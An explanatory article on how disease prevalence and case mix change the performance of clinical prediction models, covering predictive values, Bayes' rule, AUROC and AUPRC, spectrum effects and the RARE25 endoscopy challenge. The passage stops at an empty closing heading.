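# Auditing clinical AI when disease prevalence and case mix differ from the development population

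## What must an auditor judge when a clinical model moves to new patients?

A clinical prediction model is a formula or trained program that uses a patient's hospital records (age, blood results, a scan) to estimate whether the patient has a disease or will suffer a later event such as sepsis or death. In a 2025 survey of 2,203 US hospitals, 70% used AI to predict the course or risks of inpatients (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026, *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*). Among hospitals with predictive AI, 74% had models from the company that supplies their electronic records and 68% had models from other outside firms. Most of these hospitals therefore rely at least partly on models built by other organisations, usually with data from patients elsewhere.

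Developers train and first validate a model on one group of patients, the development population, and a hospital plans to use it on another, the target population. An auditor is whoever must judge whether the accuracy measured in the development population will hold in the target population. This could be a hospital committee, an outside firm or a regulator's reviewer; *Operationalizing fair AI in healthcare*, a 2026 review, found no harmonised guidance on the roles an audit team needs.

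### Scores, thresholds and alerts

Most models output a score, usually a number between 0 and 1 that stands for a probability. The hospital picks a threshold so that clinicians can act on the score, and the software raises an alert for every patient who scores at or above the threshold.

The ADNEX model estimates before surgery how likely an ovarian tumour is to be malignant, and experts often recommend a 10% threshold for choosing the more extensive operation. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) explain in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* that this means accepting up to nine unnecessary extensive operations for each one performed on a malignant tumour. Discussions with clinicians from different countries produced defensible thresholds from 5% to 40%.

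To find out whether the alerts are right, someone has to compare them with a reference standard, the test or judgement that counts as the true diagnosis. For a tumour it may be what a pathologist sees under the microscope; for sepsis it may be the judgement of a panel of doctors who read the notes afterwards. Reference standards can also be wrong. Pavlou, Kurtz and Song (2021), in *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology*, describe a study that checked chest CT for COVID-19 against a single PCR test. CT was positive in 97% of the PCR-positive patients but negative in only 25% of the PCR-negative ones. PCR can miss early infections, so some of CT's apparent false alarms may well have been real cases.

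### The two-by-two table

Comparing a model's alerts with a reference standard sorts patients into four groups. The running example is an invented model whose developers tested it on 1,000 patients, 200 of whom had the disease.

| | Disease | No disease | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 180 | 80 | 260 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 720 | 740 |
| Total | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |

Prevalence is the share of the group that has the disease, here 20%. For a predicted future event, it is the share who go on to have the event. Sensitivity is the share of diseased patients the model flags, here 180 of 200, or 90%. Specificity is the share of non-diseased patients the model does not flag, here 720 of 800, also 90%.

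A clinician looking at an alert needs different numbers, because nobody yet knows whether the patient has the disease. The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flagged patients who have the disease, here 180 of 260, or 69%. The negative predictive value (NPV) is the share of unflagged patients who do not have it, here 720 of 740, or 97%. The alert rate is the share of all patients whom the model flags, here 26%. An auditor can measure the alert rate without knowing any diagnoses, which makes it more useful than it looks.

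All of these figures except prevalence depend on the model's threshold. In a validation study of 894 women, ADNEX at a 10% threshold caught 414 of the 434 cancers (95% sensitivity) but also flagged 164 of the 460 benign tumours (64% specificity). A higher threshold would have flagged fewer benign tumours and missed more cancers.

Two other measures use the scores themselves. The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a random diseased patient gets a higher score than a random non-diseased one; 0.5 is equivalent to guessing and 1 is perfect. ADNEX reached 0.91. The AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so dividing every ADNEX probability by 100 would leave it unchanged, although no woman could then reach the 10% threshold.

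Calibration, which the AUROC does not measure, is the agreement between predicted risks and observed frequencies. Of the patients to whom a model gives a 10% risk, about 10% should have the disease. ADNEX ranked the 894 women well but underestimated their risk overall. Its probabilities added up to roughly 353 cancers, but the women had 434.

Finally, net benefit reintroduces a value judgement about how bad a false alarm is relative to a missed case. That judgement sets the weight on false positives. Net benefit equals true positives minus weighted false positives, divided by the number of patients. At a 10% threshold, a false alarm counts one ninth as much as a caught cancer, so ADNEX has a net benefit of (414 − 164/9) / 894, or 0.44.

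### Prevalence and case mix

Prevalence is a single number, while case mix is the make-up of a patient group: how severe the disease is, how old the patients are, what other illnesses they have, and how many patients without the disease have a condition that resembles it.

Prevalence and case mix can each change without the other. Two chest clinics might both have pneumonia in 20% of their patients. At the first, the pneumonias are advanced and the other patients are fairly well. At the second, the pneumonias are early and faint, and half of the other patients have heart failure, which can look much the same on an x-ray. The prevalence is identical, but detecting pneumonia would be a good deal harder for a model at the second clinic. Prevalence can also change while case mix stays roughly the same. At a single clinic, more of the coughing patients may have influenza in January than in July,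 while those who have it look much the same in both months.

Prevalence and case mix tend to change together in real hospitals. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) describes a study of women with ovarian tumours at 17 centres in seven countries. At specialist oncology centres 26% of the tumours were malignant, compared with 10% at other centres. Among the nine largest centres, mean age ranged from 43 to 56 and the median width of the largest lesion from 49 to 70 millimetres. Even oncology centres within Italy differed from one another. An auditor therefore needs to know the local case mix as well as the prevalence, because they affect different measures. Predictive values shift with prevalence by Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence, while sensitivity and specificity can shift with case mix,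 which is called the spectrum effect.

### Why development data rarely match the place of use

Part of the reason is the number of patients required. In a clinic where 2% of patients have the disease, a developer who wants 200 diseased patients must enrol about 10,000 consecutive patients and establish the true diagnosis in each. Few can do that, so they enrich the sample by adding known cases until diseased patients make up a large share of it. *Simulating mismatch between calibration and target population in AI for mammography* defends the practice for breast screening, where a consecutive sample with enough cancers is too large for most institutions to collect and process. In that study, an enriched sample gave results statistically similar to those from a consecutive one, provided that the researchers collected it stringently and reweighted it to a realistic ratio of cancers to healthy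 women.

Without that reweighting, the prevalence in the test set is whatever the developer chose. *Scoping review of regulatory transparency in AI-based radiology software* reports that, in the studies behind several Japanese approvals of COVID-19 imaging software, 83 of 190 patients in one test set and 87 of 174 in another were infected. These shares are probably well above what most clinics would see. Sixteen of the 20 products in that part of the review had a case count but no demographic breakdown, so their case mix is unknown.

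Case-control sampling distorts the case mix as well as the prevalence. The developer recruits patients with a known diagnosis and, separately, people known to be free of it. Pavlou and colleagues note that this tends to bring in "the sickest of the sick" and the "healthiest of the healthy", leaving out the hard-to-diagnose cases in between. They cite a review of 184 diagnostic studies in which case-control designs overstated performance threefold compared with studies that recruited everybody from one population. Selection can also inflate a test's apparent accuracy in less obvious ways. Emergency clinicians' ultrasound for leg clots had a sensitivity of 70% when tested on consecutive patients, whereas studies that did not take patients consecutively reported 100%, possibly because they left out difficult scans.

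Developers mostly work in large teaching hospitals, which receive patients other doctors have already selected for referral. *Targeted Development and Validation of Clinical Prediction Models in Secondary Care Settings* describes a review of 50 studies in which every study that reported its setting used data from specialist or academic centres. One of these studies tested a model from a specialist centre in ordinary hospitals, where the patients were older and had more risk factors but the outcome was rarer. The model severely overestimated their risk.

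Researchers often validate models on the data they can get. Riley, Archer and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 2)*, give the example of UK Biobank, a large research cohort that recruited only people aged 40 to 69, which leaves a model's validity uncertain for anyone else. Country and year matter too. T-MACS, a model for heart attacks in emergency patients with chest pain, was developed and validated in Manchester. Sperrin, Riley and colleagues (2022) argue in *Targeted validation* that a later validation in Australia and New Zealand offers little evidence about a hospital in London, though it would be very valuable to one in Sydney. Even if a hospital keeps using its own model, its patients will change. Among patients admitted to US veterans' hospitals, the incidence of hospital-acquired kidney injury fell from 7.7% to 6.2% between 2003 and 2012, while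 the patients became older and more of them had had cancer or diabetes.

Newer test collections still have this problem. *Synthetic Hospital* (2026), a benchmark of artificial patient records for clinical AI systems, takes its cases from medical-education material, which favours instructive patients over typical ones. Its developers state that they did not calibrate it to any real population. A high score may be some evidence of diagnostic skill, but very little evidence of how many false alarms a ward would get.

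### Patients, scanners and records

Two hospitals can also differ in ways unrelated to their patients. *Causality matters in medical imaging* (2019) distinguishes five kinds of shift. Population shift is a change in who the patients are, prevalence shift in how common the disease is, and manifestation shift in how the disease appears in the body. The two unrelated to patients are acquisition shift, a change in the scanner or its settings, and annotation shift, a change in who labels the images or the rules they follow.

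A model's performance can depend heavily on equipment. Van Calster and colleagues describe a model that detected hip fractures on radiographs with an AUROC of 0.78. When researchers compared fracture patients with non-fracture patients of similar age, sex, build and symptoms, the AUROC fell to 0.67. When they also matched on the scanner and on how urgently the doctor had ordered the image, it fell to 0.52, close to chance. Much of the model's apparent skill seems to have come from the scanner and the circumstances of the image, so a hospital that uses its machines differently could not count on that skill.

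Differences in record-keeping can do similar damage and are harder to notice. In a study of 2,407 women with ovarian tumours, the share recorded as using hormonal therapy ranged from about 0 to 20% depending on which clinician had examined them. A later survey suggested that some clinicians had asked more thoroughly than others, and that they disagreed about what counted. A model that uses this entry could therefore receive different inputs for the same woman at two clinics. Youssef, Pencina and colleagues (2023) argue in *All models are local* that nobody can guarantee a model will generalise once its inputs reflect how a hospital delivers care as well as the patient's biology.

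An auditor has to distinguish these causes, not just detect that the data look different, because the remedies differ. According to *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (2024), a correction that works well for a change of scanner will fail when the change is in prevalence.

### What the auditor has in hand

An auditor usually starts with the developer's validation report, which often gives little detail. Lin, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*, read the public summaries of 691 AI devices that the US Food and Drug Administration had cleared by July 2023. Only 24% of the summaries gave a sensitivity, 22% a specificity and 6% a PPV. Nearly half did not state the study design, and fewer than 5% described the patients' demographics, so a reader could seldom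 tell what case mix the figures came from. Windecker, Baj and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use*, looked at 903 devices a year later and found that 56% had a reported clinical performance study. The developer may give a customer more than it publishes, so an auditor should ask for it.

The auditor can also easily obtain the model's outputs on local patients. Youssef and colleagues recommend running a model in "silent mode", in which it records its scores while clinicians work without them. A few weeks of this will give the auditor the local alert rate, the full distribution of scores, and the ages and other recorded features of the patients scored.

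Confirmed local diagnoses are scarce. A proper check needs both the model's prediction and the reference-standard outcome for every patient in the sample, and establishing that outcome can require a biopsy, an expert reading or months of waiting. The confirmed diagnoses a hospital does have tend to come from patients someone already suspected of having the disease. If doctors investigate only the patients the model flags, the cases it missed never enter the record.

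Specialists disagree about how much an auditor can rely on the developer's study. Youssef and colleagues want a test at every site before deployment and regular tests afterwards. They point out that nobody has a validated measure of how similar two populations are, and that hospitals with similar patients may still have very different workflows and machines. Sperrin and colleagues accept that a model is only ever "valid for" a particular population, but they think a full new study may be unnecessary if earlier validations come from sufficiently similar settings and the model has generalised well across them. Otherwise, they say, the auditor should describe the gap between the existing evidence and the new setting and state the assumptions needed to bridge it.

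Who is right probably depends on the figure in question. Suppose the invented model's report gives a sensitivity of 90%, a specificity of 90%, a PPV of 69% and an AUROC, all from patients with a disease prevalence of 20%, but the prevalence at the new clinic is 2%. The auditor must judge which figures the clinic can use unchanged, which can be recalculated from the new prevalence, and which require reference tests on some of the clinic's own patients.

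## What happens to a model's alerts when only the prevalence changes?

Suppose the new clinic differs from the development population only in prevalence, with 2% of its patients having the disease instead of 20%. Its patients with the disease are as ill as those in the developer's study, and its patients without the disease also resemble the developer's. The invented model's sensitivity and specificity then both stay at 90%. Real clinics rarely differ in prevalence alone, but in this simple case the lower prevalence is enough to make most of the model's alerts wrong.

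### The same model at 20% and at 2%

| Per 1,000 patients | Prevalence 20% | Prevalence 2% |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with the disease | 200 | 20 |
| True alerts | 180 | 18 |
| Missed cases | 20 | 2 |
| Patients without the disease | 800 | 980 |
| False alerts | 80 | 98 |
| Alert rate | 26% | 11.6% |
| PPV | 69% | 16% |
| NPV | 97.3% | 99.8% |

About two in three alerts were correct in the development population, compared with about one in six at the new clinic. True alerts fall tenfold because there are a tenth as many diseased patients, while false alerts rise slightly because more patients do not have the disease.

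Staff might not notice the problem at first, because the alert rate falls by more than half, which may feel like an improvement. But the clinic gets 98 false alerts per 1,000 patients instead of 80. The alert rate could not fall much further, because the model would flag 10% of patients even if none of them had the disease.

The NPV rises because the disease is less common at the clinic. There, 98% of patients don't have it, so even a program that raised alerts at random would have an NPV of about 98%. The model still misses one in ten patients who have the disease.

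### Bayes' rule, in proportions and in odds

The table is Bayes' rule worked out in patients. Written in proportions, it covers any prevalence:

PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

NPV = (specificity × (1 − prevalence)) / (specificity × (1 − prevalence) + (1 − sensitivity) × prevalence)

The PPV is the rate of true alerts divided by the rate of all alerts, true and false. At the new clinic, the overall alert rate is 0.018 + 0.098 = 0.116, so the PPV is 0.018 / 0.116 = 0.155.

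Using odds makes the same calculation short enough to do mentally. The odds of disease are the number of patients with it divided by the number without it, so a prevalence of 20% is odds of 1 to 4, and 2% is odds of 1 to 49. The positive likelihood ratio, which is sensitivity divided by (1 − specificity), is how many times more likely an alert is for a patient with the disease than for one without it. For the invented model it is 0.9 / 0.1, or 9. Multiplying the odds of disease by this ratio gives the odds that an alert is right, which are 9 to 4 (a probability of 69%) in the development population and 9 to 49 (16%) at the clinic.

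For patients without an alert, the multiplier is the negative likelihood ratio, (1 − sensitivity) / specificity, which is one ninth here. The odds that such a patient has the disease are therefore 1 to 36 in the development population and 1 to 441 at the clinic.

To get its PPV back to 69% at a prevalence of 2%, the model would need a likelihood ratio of about 110. If its sensitivity stayed at 90%, its specificity would have to be 99.2%. Better sensitivity would hardly help. A model that caught every diseased patient but still flagged 10% of the others would have a PPV of 17%.

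For very rare conditions, even excellent tests give mostly false alarms. Romero-Brufau, Huddleston and colleagues (2015), in *Why the C-statistic is not informative to evaluate early warning scores*, describe an 18-year-old blood donor who tested positive for HIV about twenty years earlier. The test had a sensitivity of almost 100% and a specificity of 99.5%, a likelihood ratio of about 200. But only about 2 in 10,000 women like her carried the virus, so the probability that she did was around 4%. Algorithms that search health records for people with undiagnosed rare diseases face the same problem. *Evaluating algorithmic approaches to rare disease case-finding* reports that their median specificity was 99.9966%, but their median PPV was only 3.1% after adjustment to the diseases' real prevalence.

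### Predictive values in real tools

O'Sullivan, Grigg and colleagues (2020), in *Accuracy of Smartphone Camera Applications for Detecting Atrial Fibrillation*, reviewed ten studies of apps that read the pulse from a fingertip with a phone's camera. The apps look for atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm that raises the risk of stroke. The apps' pooled sensitivity was 94.2% and their pooled specificity was 95.8%. Of the 3,852 people in the studies, 24% had the condition, and at that prevalence Bayes' rule gives a PPV of about 88%.

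Screening would mean using the apps on older people without a diagnosis, of whom perhaps 1.3% to 3.2% have the condition. O'Sullivan and colleagues modelled a PPV of 19.3% at the lower prevalence and 37.5% at the higher, with an NPV above 99% in both cases. Putting the pooled sensitivity and specificity straight into Bayes' rule gives slightly higher PPVs, 23% and 43%.

That is a forecast, but *Automated detection of hyperdense artery sign on non-contrast CT* describes a case where researchers observed the change. Their software looks for a sign of a blocked brain artery on the scans of people with suspected stroke. In the first group, 105 of 159 patients had a blockage, and 80 of the 87 alerts were right, a PPV of 92%. The researchers calculated that the PPV would be 71.5% if 30% of patients had a blockage and sensitivity and specificity stayed the same. They then ran the software on 226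 consecutive patients at one hospital, where blockages were less common. Sensitivity and specificity held up, but the PPV fell.

Whether a low PPV is acceptable depends on what the alert sets off. At the new clinic, staff would have to check 116 people to find 18 cases, or between six and seven people per case. That might be acceptable if the check is a quick look at the patient. If it is a biopsy, the clinic would do 98 needless ones for every 1,000 patients. Romero-Brufau and colleagues consider a PPV below 50% acceptable for early warning scores, which flag inpatients whose condition may be about to worsen, because a nurse or doctor can usually confirm or rule out the problem with a brief assessment. A meta-analysis of AI for brain bleeds, *Diagnostic performance and clinical applications of artificial intelligence for intracranial bleeding detection*, similarly accepts a PPV between 50%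 and 61% among unselected emergency patients. There, a false alert mostly means that a radiologist reads a normal scan sooner than necessary.

### Which summary measures move

Validation reports often lead with a single summary figure, which may or may not depend on prevalence. Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026), in *Performance metrics in machine learning*, lowered the prevalence from 10% to 1% while keeping sensitivity and specificity fixed, and found that 11 of 22 measures changed. For the invented model, four common measures are as follows.

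| Measure | Definition | Prevalence 20% | Prevalence 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Share of all patients the model classifies correctly | 90% | 90% |
| F1 | Harmonic mean of PPV and sensitivity | 0.78 | 0.26 |
| Matthews correlation | Correlation between alerts and true diagnoses | 0.73 | 0.35 |
| Balanced accuracy | Mean of sensitivity and specificity | 90% | 90% |

Accuracy stays the same here only because the invented model's sensitivity and specificity are both 90%, and accuracy is the average of the two, weighted by prevalence. Baygin and colleagues also worked through an example with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%. As they lowered the prevalence from 50% to 0.1%, accuracy rose from 85% to 90%, while the PPV fell from 89% to under 1%. At the new clinic, a program that never raised an alert would be more accurate than the invented model, because it would be correct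 for 98% of patients rather than 90%.

F1 and the Matthews correlation drop sharply even though the model is the same. So an auditor who sees an F1 of 0.78 from one hospital and 0.26 from another cannot conclude that the model works worse at the second.

The precision–recall curve has the same property. It plots PPV (which machine-learning researchers call precision) against sensitivity (recall) at every possible threshold, and the area under it is the AUPRC. McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, give a pair of formulas that show where prevalence gets in. Take each diseased patient in turn, set the threshold at that patient's score, and record the false-positive rate, which is the share of non-diseased patients who score higher. Then:

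AUROC = 1 − average of (false-positive rate)

AUPRC = 1 − (1 − prevalence) × average of (false-positive rate / alert rate)

The first formula does not include prevalence, but the second includes it twice, in the factor (1 − prevalence) and through the alert rate. By Bayes' rule, multiplying the quantity that the second formula averages by (1 − prevalence) gives the share of alerts that are false, so the AUPRC is an average PPV.

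Baygin and colleagues showed the difference with artificial scores for 100 diseased and 100 non-diseased patients. They then repeated each non-diseased score 99 times, which lowered the prevalence to 1% and changed nothing else. The AUROC was 0.866 both times. Average precision, the usual estimate of the AUPRC, fell from 0.884 to 0.354. That is still well above the score of about 0.01 that a model ranking patients at random would get at 1% prevalence.

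### What the steady measures leave out

Researchers disagree about whether the AUROC is misleading when a disease is rare. Romero-Brufau and colleagues think it is, at least for early warning scores, since only about 2 in 100 inpatients deteriorate on a given day. They compare two made-up scores. The first has an AUROC of 0.93, but its best PPV is about 11%, so staff must assess nine patients to find one who is deteriorating. The second has an AUROC of 0.88, but at one of its thresholds staff need to assess only three. At that threshold it catches 70% of deteriorating patients, compared with 85% for the first score, a trade-off many wards would probably accept.

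Van Calster and colleagues see "no grounds to call AUROC misleading". They argue that it measures how well a model separates diseased from non-diseased patients and should not be expected to measure the consequences of false alarms. They do not recommend the AUPRC as a replacement, because it depends on prevalence as well as separation and leaves out the patients the model correctly does not flag. McDermott and colleagues also reject the common advice to prefer the AUPRC for rare outcomes. They prove that it improves most when ranking errors among the highest scores are fixed, which can favour groups of patients in whom the disease is more common.

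Van Calster and colleagues seem right about what the AUROC means, and Romero-Brufau and colleagues are right about how people use it. A hospital that reads an AUROC of 0.93 as "most alerts will be correct" is mistaken, and it can't detect the mistake from the AUROC alone. An auditor can avoid this mistake by asking for the PPV and the number of alerts per 100 patients, calculated at the clinic's own prevalence and the threshold it will use.

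Balanced accuracy is also weak because it gives equal weight to a point of sensitivity and a point of specificity. At the new clinic, losing one point of specificity adds about ten false alerts per 1,000 patients, while losing one point of sensitivity adds 0.2 missed cases. A rival model with a sensitivity of 81% and a specificity of 99% would have a balanced accuracy of 90%, the same as the invented model's. But per 1,000 patients it would raise about 10 false alerts instead of 98 and find 16 of the 20 cases instead of 18. Its PPV would be 62%.

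Bentley, Catanzaro and Ganiats (2012), in *Implications of the impact of prevalence on test thresholds and outcomes*, compared two blood tests for latent tuberculosis. One had a sensitivity of 81% and a specificity of 99%, and the other had a sensitivity of 88% and a specificity of 86%. In the United States, where they put the prevalence at 4.7%, switching to the more sensitive test would produce about 38 extra false positives for each extra case found. In Ivory Coast, where they put it at 54.6%, the switch would produce 1.5 extra false positives per extra case. They assumed that each test performed equally well in every country, which they called "somewhat artificial".

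Balanced accuracy is the average of sensitivity and specificity, so it can change when they do. In the experiments in *Area under the ROC Curve has the Most Consistent Evaluation* (2024), which used a fixed cutoff of 0.5, sensitivity, specificity and balanced accuracy all changed with prevalence. The AUROC stayed mostly flat, apart from fluctuations at very low prevalence.

### The RARE25 challenge

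RARE25, a 2025 competition, tested this on real medical images. Jaspers, Caetano and colleagues (2026) report the results in *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting*. The task was to spot early cancerous growth (neoplasia) in people with Barrett's oesophagus, a change in the lining of the gullet that follows long-term acid reflux. Doctors regularly inspect these patients with an endoscope, but well under 1% develop cancer in any year, so nearly all the images are normal.

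The organisers released 3,095 training images, of which 158 showed neoplasia. Eleven teams from seven countries submitted final models, which the organisers ran on a hidden test set from 12 medical centres. The test set had 23,176 images without neoplasia and 3,232 with it, a prevalence of 12%. The main score was the PPV at the threshold where a model detected 90% of the neoplasia images.

Because neoplasia is much rarer in routine surveillance than the 12% in the original test set, the organisers also built 1,000 resampled test sets. Each kept all the normal images and included about 232 neoplasia images, one for every 100 normal ones, drawn at random with replacement. They took the median score across the 1,000 sets.

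The winning team, from the German Cancer Research Center, combined 40 models. Its PPV was 0.32 on the full test set, but its median PPV after resampling was 0.035, and no team's median reached 0.04. The winner's AUROC on the full set was 0.92, which most readers would consider strong. It also had the highest AUPRC on the full set, 0.822, but a University of Tokyo team had the highest median AUPRC after resampling, 0.532.

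Bayes' rule can show how much of the fall in PPV comes from prevalence:

1. In the full test set the odds of neoplasia were 3,232 to 23,176, or 0.139.
2. A PPV of 0.32 means odds of 0.32 to 0.68, or 0.47, that an alert was right.
3. Dividing 0.47 by 0.139 gives a likelihood ratio of about 3.4. With a sensitivity of 90%, that implies a specificity of about 73%.
4. At one neoplasia image per 100 normal ones, the odds that an alert is right are 3.4 / 100, which is a PPV of 0.033.

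The organisers measured 0.035, so prevalence accounts for nearly all of the drop. The small difference is probably noise, since each resampled set has few neoplasia images and the threshold that catches 90% of them varies between sets. The winning system would raise roughly 6,200 false alerts to find 209 of the 232 neoplasia images, or about 30 for each true one.

The match is close partly because the organisers changed the prevalence by reusing the same images, which keeps sensitivity and specificity almost fixed. A new hospital would bring new images. During development, the Tokyo team's model had an average AUROC of 0.95 on held-back parts of the training data, but 0.77 on a separate development set. A change in prevalence alone does not lower an AUROC like that. Jaspers and colleagues attribute the drop to differences in imaging conditions and between medical centres.

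## Do sensitivity and specificity stay the same when the patients differ?

The forecast for the new clinic assumed that the invented model's sensitivity and specificity would stay at 90%. The simple argument for this is that sensitivity depends only on patients who have the disease and specificity only on those who don't, so changing the ratio between the two groups should affect neither. Barton, Ethier and colleagues (2017), in *An ontological analysis of medical Bayesian indicators of performance*, trace the assumption to Ledley and Lusted, who treated both measures as independent of the population in an early article on Bayesian reasoning in medicine.

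The arithmetic is correct, but it covers only changes in prevalence, and in real hospitals the case mix tends to change as well.

### Spectrum bias or spectrum effect

Ransohoff and Feinstein (1978), in *Problems of spectrum and bias in evaluating the efficacy of diagnostic tests*, reviewed a series of investigations to find out why many tests had proved worthless after early optimism. They identified two faults that can make a test look better than it is. Researchers may test too narrow a range of patients, either with the disease or without it. They may also let the test result influence the diagnosis, or the diagnosis influence how they read the test.

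The variation in a test's sensitivity and specificity between patient groups became known as spectrum bias. Mulherin and Miller argued in 2002 for "spectrum effect" instead, because "bias" suggests a badly designed study, and a test can have a sensitivity of 95% in a hospital and 70% in general practice even if both studies are flawless. Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin (2016), in *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis*, also prefer "spectrum effect" because the variation is inherent in testing different groups. Willis (2008), in *Spectrum bias*, kept the older term. He was writing for family doctors, who need to know how a test performs in patients like their own, because an average over a broad population may give them the wrong figure.

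Elie and Coste (2008), in *A methodological framework to distinguish spectrum effects from spectrum biases*, call any variation in sensitivity or specificity between groups a spectrum effect. They call it a spectrum bias when the likelihood ratios, and so the probability of disease after a given result, vary too. Sensitivity and specificity can shift together in a way that leaves one likelihood ratio unchanged. If the invented model's sensitivity fell to 72% and its specificity rose to 92%, an alert would still multiply the odds of disease by 9. But the absence of an alert would be less reassuring, because the negative likelihood ratio would rise from 0.11 to 0.30.

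### Disease as a cut on a continuum

Many diagnoses depend on a cutoff on a continuous scale. Doctors diagnose diabetes when fasting glucose is 7.0 mmol/L or more, although nothing abrupt happens in the body at that level. A blood test only estimates the true level, and its errors are most likely to change the diagnosis for people near the cutoff.

Suppose the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.5 mmol/L. A person whose true level is 7.1 will measure below 7 about 42% of the time, while a person at 9 almost never will. In a hospital clinic where one in ten diabetic patients is at 7.1 and the rest are at 9, the test has a sensitivity of 96%. In a town where half of the people with diabetes are at 7.1 and the rest are at 9, its sensitivity is 79%, even though the laboratory, the threshold and the size of the errors are the same.

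Specificity also depends on how far people are from the threshold. Healthy people with a true value of 6.9 often measure above 7, but those at 5 don't. Where diabetes is rare, most people are far below the threshold, so a smaller share of healthy people test positive and specificity is higher.

Usher-Smith and colleagues simulated this by giving each person a true value and an imperfect measurement of it. They then raised or lowered the average true value while keeping the diagnostic threshold fixed. As prevalence fell, sensitivity fell and specificity rose. Each varied by about 30%, and the likelihood ratios changed tenfold.

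They based their approach on *Variation of sensitivity, specificity, likelihood ratios and predictive values with disease prevalence* (1997), in which Brenner and Gefeller noticed that predictive values still vary strongly with prevalence, but usually less than they would if sensitivity and specificity were fixed. When a disease becomes rarer in this way, there are fewer true alerts, but also fewer borderline healthy people to cause false ones. The PPV of 16% forecast for the new clinic may therefore be too pessimistic.

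That reassurance depends on the developer having tested patients from one continuous population. In a second simulation, Usher-Smith and colleagues split the true values into two separate groups, as might happen if researchers recruited cases from a hospital and healthy controls from the community, so few people had values near the cutoff. At 20% prevalence, sensitivity was 98% and specificity 99%, compared with 85% and 95% in the continuous population.

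They also give a hypothetical example of the damage this can do. A family doctor is considering a test for bacterial infection in patients with symptoms such as a sore throat or blocked nose, about 10% of whom have one. The doctor finds two reports:

| | Case-control study | General-population study |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 40 infected patients from an ear, nose and throat clinic, 60 controls from an orthopaedic clinic | A cross-section of the population, 10% infected |
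| Sensitivity | 97% | 72% |
| Specificity | 97% | 92% |
| PPV at 10% prevalence | 78% | 50% |

A doctor who relied on the case-control study would overstate the probability of infection by 28 percentage points, even when applying Bayes' rule correctly with the right local prevalence. Some patients would probably get antibiotics they did not need.

### Severity, referral and look-alike conditions

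Even a disease that is either present or absent can be harder to find in some patients than in others. Lunet, Peleteiro and colleagues (2009), in *Sensitivity is not an intrinsic property of a diagnostic test*, looked for *Helicobacter pylori*, a bacterium that infects the stomach, in 106 people with indigestion in Portugal and 102 in Mozambique. Experienced pathologists examined biopsies from both countries under the microscope by the same method, with a DNA test (PCR) as the reference standard. The pathologists found 100 of 104 infections in Portugal (96%) but only 63 of 95 in Mozambique (66%).

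Prevalence can't explain why the pathologists' sensitivity was lower in Mozambique than in Portugal, since more than 90% of both groups were infected. The infections in Mozambique seem to have been lighter. Among those that both PCR and the pathologists detected, 21% had a mild density of bacteria, compared with 5% in Portugal. The laboratories extracted the DNA differently, but Lunet and colleagues point out that if PCR had missed infections in Mozambique, the pathologists' true sensitivity there would be even lower.

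Sensitivity can depend just as much on who comes forward for testing. Kendall, Denkinger and colleagues (2025), in *Whom tuberculosis tests detect and why it matters*, modelled a cheap test, similar to a tongue swab, that finds tuberculosis only when there are plenty of bacteria in the airways. They estimated that it would detect 68% of cases among people who seek care for symptoms, 55% among people who report a cough when screened, and 33% of all cases in the general population. People with more bacteria tend to have worse symptoms and so are more likely to go to a clinic, where the test therefore detects a larger share of cases. An AI system that reads chest X-rays showed a milder version of the same pattern, with a sensitivity of 96% in people with a high bacterial load and 82% in people with a low one.

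Kendall and colleagues conclude that a test's lasting property is the level of disease it can detect. Its sensitivity in a particular group is then the share of that group's diseased patients who are above that level.

Referral to specialists filters patients too. Elie and Coste reanalysed a French study of 1,781 women. Each had a cervical smear followed by colposcopy, a magnified examination of the cervix, and a biopsy if anything looked abnormal. Most were attending routine screening, but 461 were at referral clinics because an earlier smear had been abnormal.

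| | Screening | Referral clinics |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 1,320 | 461 |
| Prevalence | 5% | 62% |
| Routine reading: sensitivity | 70% | 93% |
| Routine reading: specificity | 94% | 60% |
| Blind reading: sensitivity | 75% | 89% |
| Blind reading: specificity | 92% | 77% |

The low specificity at the referral clinics is not very surprising. All the women there had already had an abnormal smear, so those without disease were largely women whose cells tend to look suspicious anyway. Someone who applied the clinics' routine figures to screening would predict that about 12% of positive smears were correct, when about 40% actually were.

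For the blind reading, two pathologists examined each slide without knowing the woman's history, and settled disagreements by rereading the slide or asking an independent expert. This cut the gap in specificity between the two settings from 34 points to 15. Some of the original gap probably arose because pathologists expected to find disease in women from a referral clinic. An auditor might not see that part of the gap in a model, since a program with a fixed threshold applies the same rule to every slide. The remaining 15 points are harder to explain this way.

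Conditions that resemble the disease lower specificity wherever they are common. Usher-Smith and colleagues give the example of B-type natriuretic peptide, a substance in the blood used to help diagnose heart failure, which can also be high in people with kidney failure or high pressure in the lung arteries. Kendall and colleagues note that people who have recovered from tuberculosis may have damaged lungs on an X-ray and leftover bacterial DNA in their sputum. If such conditions were common at the new clinic and lowered the invented model's specificity to 80%, its PPV would be about 8%, half the original forecast.

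A reported sensitivity is therefore an average over the diseased patients in the study. In the French study, the smear caught 95% of the 282 diseased women who tested positive for human papillomavirus (HPV), which causes cervical cancer, but 64% of the 73 who tested negative. The overall sensitivity was 89%. If half of the diseased women had been HPV-negative, it would have been about 80%, with sensitivity unchanged within each group. Weisenthal and Chowdhry (2025), in *The information mismatch, and how to fix it*, observe that current studies still define sensitivity and specificity without adjusting for patients' characteristics, despite repeated recommendations to do so. An auditor needs the subgroup results to reweight the average for local patients.

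### Evidence from thousands of studies

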